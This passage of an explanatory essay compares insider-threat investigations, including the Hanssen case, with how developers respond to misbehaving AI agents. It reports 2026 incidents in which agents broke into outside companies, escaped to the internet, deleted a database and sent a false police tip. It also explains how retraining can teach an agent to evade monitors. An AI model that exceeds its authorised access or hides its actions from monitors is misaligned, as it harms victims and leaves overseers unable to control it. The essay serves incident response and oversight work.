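Dismissal requires less proof than prosecution, but a dismissed employee may want revenge, as the humiliated chief information officer did. CISA added material on dismissals and other involuntary departures to its insider guide in September 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

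A spy's own account can help an employer assess the damage. Hanssen pleaded guilty under an agreement that required him to answer the government's questions, and the inspector general's staff interviewed him at length. His answers were not always believable. He said he stopped spying in 1991 out of guilt, but he had just learned of a new search for spies when he stopped.

### Replaying, resetting and retraining a model

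Unlike an employer investigating a person, a developer can stop a suspected model, keep an exact copy to study, and put that copy back into the situation where the harm occurred to see what it does. The developer can also read what the model wrote while deciding what to do, whereas the FBI had to infer Hanssen's thinking from what he said years later.

However, a replay may not reproduce the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, since an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. If a model does the harmful thing in only one replay in 200, the developer needs about 600 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The developer also needs to have saved the model's files, instructions and tools as they were during the incident. If the model had been reading a live website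 that has since changed, even 600 replays might not reproduce the behavior.

The model's written reasoning can be incomplete too. It is good evidence if the model plainly wrote that it was breaking a rule, but a model may also have been pursuing a goal it didn't mention.

The developer can then reset the model by starting a fresh copy without the old one's memory. This is enough if the problem came from something the old copy had read or been told, provided the new copy doesn't encounter it too. If the problem came from training, every fresh copy will have it, and the developer has to retrain the model or withdraw it.

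### What it costs to withdraw a model

Because withdrawing a model removes every copy at once, a company has far more to lose by it than by suspending one employee.

Suppose an employee does work worth $10,000 a month and could do $1 million of harm in that time if disloyal. Suspending this employee for a month is worthwhile if the chance of disloyalty is above 1%. If 1,000 copies of a model each do the same amount of work, suspending them all costs $10 million a month.

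| Harm the copies could do together in a month | Share the company would have to pay for | Chance of disloyalty that justifies suspension |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All | 1% |
| $100 million | All | 10% |
| $100 million | Half | 20% |

If the possible harm grows in proportion to the number of copies, the company should be as quick to suspend the model as the employee, but it has reason to wait for stronger suspicion if the harm has a ceiling. In the last row, half the harm would fall on outsiders, as it might when agents break into other companies' systems. A company that ignores those losses will keep the model running when it should not.

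The company knows quite accurately what suspending the model would cost, but the chance that the model is disloyal is a matter of judgement. Investigators whose colleagues need the model back may put that chance at 15% when they would otherwise have said 25%. They can do so without lying, because an innocent explanation is usually available, such as a badly configured test or an unclear instruction, and it is often correct.

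Anthropic mainly blamed its models' break-ins on faults in the test software and in how people ran the tests, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The internet connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but it does not fully explain why they carried on when there were signs that a target was real, as one model did in most of Anthropic's reruns of its incident.

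Before they begin, investigators can protect themselves by writing down which results would count against the innocent explanation. It also helps to have a replacement ready. If an older model can do 80% of the work, the suspension in the example costs only $2 million, and the threshold in the last row falls from 20% to 4%. But if the older model was trained in much the same way, it may have the same fault.

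### Removing the sign without the cause

Retraining is attractive because the company can keep using the model, which appears to be fixed. But the training may teach the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects.

Suppose a coding agent switches off a log 100 times a month because logging slows it down, and a monitor catches 90 of those cases. The developer retrains the agent with a penalty each time the monitor catches it, and the next month the monitor flags only nine cases. The developer can't tell from this count whether the agent now switches off the log ten times a month, with the monitor still catching 90% of cases, or still does so 100 times, mostly by methods the monitor doesn't recognise.

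To tell the difference, the developer could use a second monitor that had no part in the retraining, or check directly whether the log was running. The developer could also look for the cause. If training had rewarded the agent for speed, changing that reward might remove the agent's reason for touching the log.

People also learn to avoid detection. When Hanssen stopped spying in 1991, an investigator could have taken the lack of new payments as a sign that the problem was over. But he approached Russian military intelligence again in 1993, without success, and went back to the KGB in 1999.

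### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026 because of what their models had done. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. Axios reported in August that the pause covered training to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

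In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, and resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training.

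One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that someone had corrected Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew the error was a security risk, but nobody had released a new version. OpenAI's search therefore also helped other companies that use the program.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

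Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments, as it announced in August.

Both companies were therefore willing to lose weeks of work in a race where weeks matter. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though the first covered only part of its training. The September pause is more impressive because OpenAI stopped its most capable models over an incident it said it had already contained.

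But as reported, none of these measures withdrew a model that customers were already using. Delaying a new model loses future sales, while withdrawing a current one would also break products that other companies have built on it. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company would withdraw a model already in use. Several of the incidents also involved outsiders and became public, so it is hard to know what the companies would do about one that nobody else could discover.

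OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that would take more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs.

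### The October 2026 incident practices

Companies in this position can draw on ten voluntary practices that three US agencies, CISA, NIST and the NSA, issued on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) arranges them in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The advice is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

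The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's safeguards or rules, including implicit rules. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An event that nearly became a control incident counts as a near-miss.

This definition doesn't depend on intent, so a company can treat an event as an incident before deciding whether the agent was hostile or overeager. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, because nobody had told the agent to delete the database and any operator would expect it not to. The definition also makes it harder for a company to leave an incident out of the count on the grounds that the agent was only trying to finish the job. A company could still argue that an action was not "significant". The agencies tell companies to set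 their own criteria for severity, and list severity scores among the areas for future work.

The definition excludes an agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, because the agencies count its action as instructed. It also excludes a model that someone has deliberately corrupted. The TechRadar piece calls this a blind spot, and for the victim it is one, since the damage is the same. The exclusion makes more sense for a developer that wants to count what its models do without an attacker's help. But investigators often won't know at first whether there was an attacker, and until they do, they should respond the same way in either case. They should also avoid blaming an attacker too quickly, because an agent that has read hundreds of web pages has probably read something that looks like an instruction.

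National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later stages. After an incident, a company should:

- stop the agents involved automatically and pause similar ones
- cancel any passwords or other credentials the agents reached
- save the model, its environment and its logs, including actions that the safeguards blocked
- have people verify the main facts, and have models from a different family cross-check them
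- find out whether similar agents took part

The last two would have helped the FBI, which relied too heavily on its own investigators and did not look at Hanssen or his colleagues. The automatic stop is needed because agents may do harm faster than people can respond, as participants in the NIST workshop warned. They also said that disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services.

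Pausing "similar" agents could mean pausing ten with the same task or every copy of the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". Good records help avoid this. If logs show that only agents with access to one database could have caused the harm, the company can pause those first and keep the rest running while it investigates. Keeping the rest running is safe only if they couldn't do similar harm elsewhere.

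Before restarting, the company should check that its new safeguards would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should also record the decision to restart and the risk it is accepting. If the incident happened during training, the agencies want the company to recover without rewarding the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect in future. Simply penalising whatever the monitor flagged would risk making the behaviour harder to detect.

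The agencies also ask companies to notify anyone whose systems an agent broke into. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their records in July. According to TechRadar, OpenAI did not notify Australia until 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

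Such delays make it harder to assess the damage. The victim's logs may be the best evidence of what happened, because the agent may have been able to alter the developer's records but not the victim's. Many organisations delete old logs to save space, so a victim that hears about a break-in three months later may no longer have the relevant ones.
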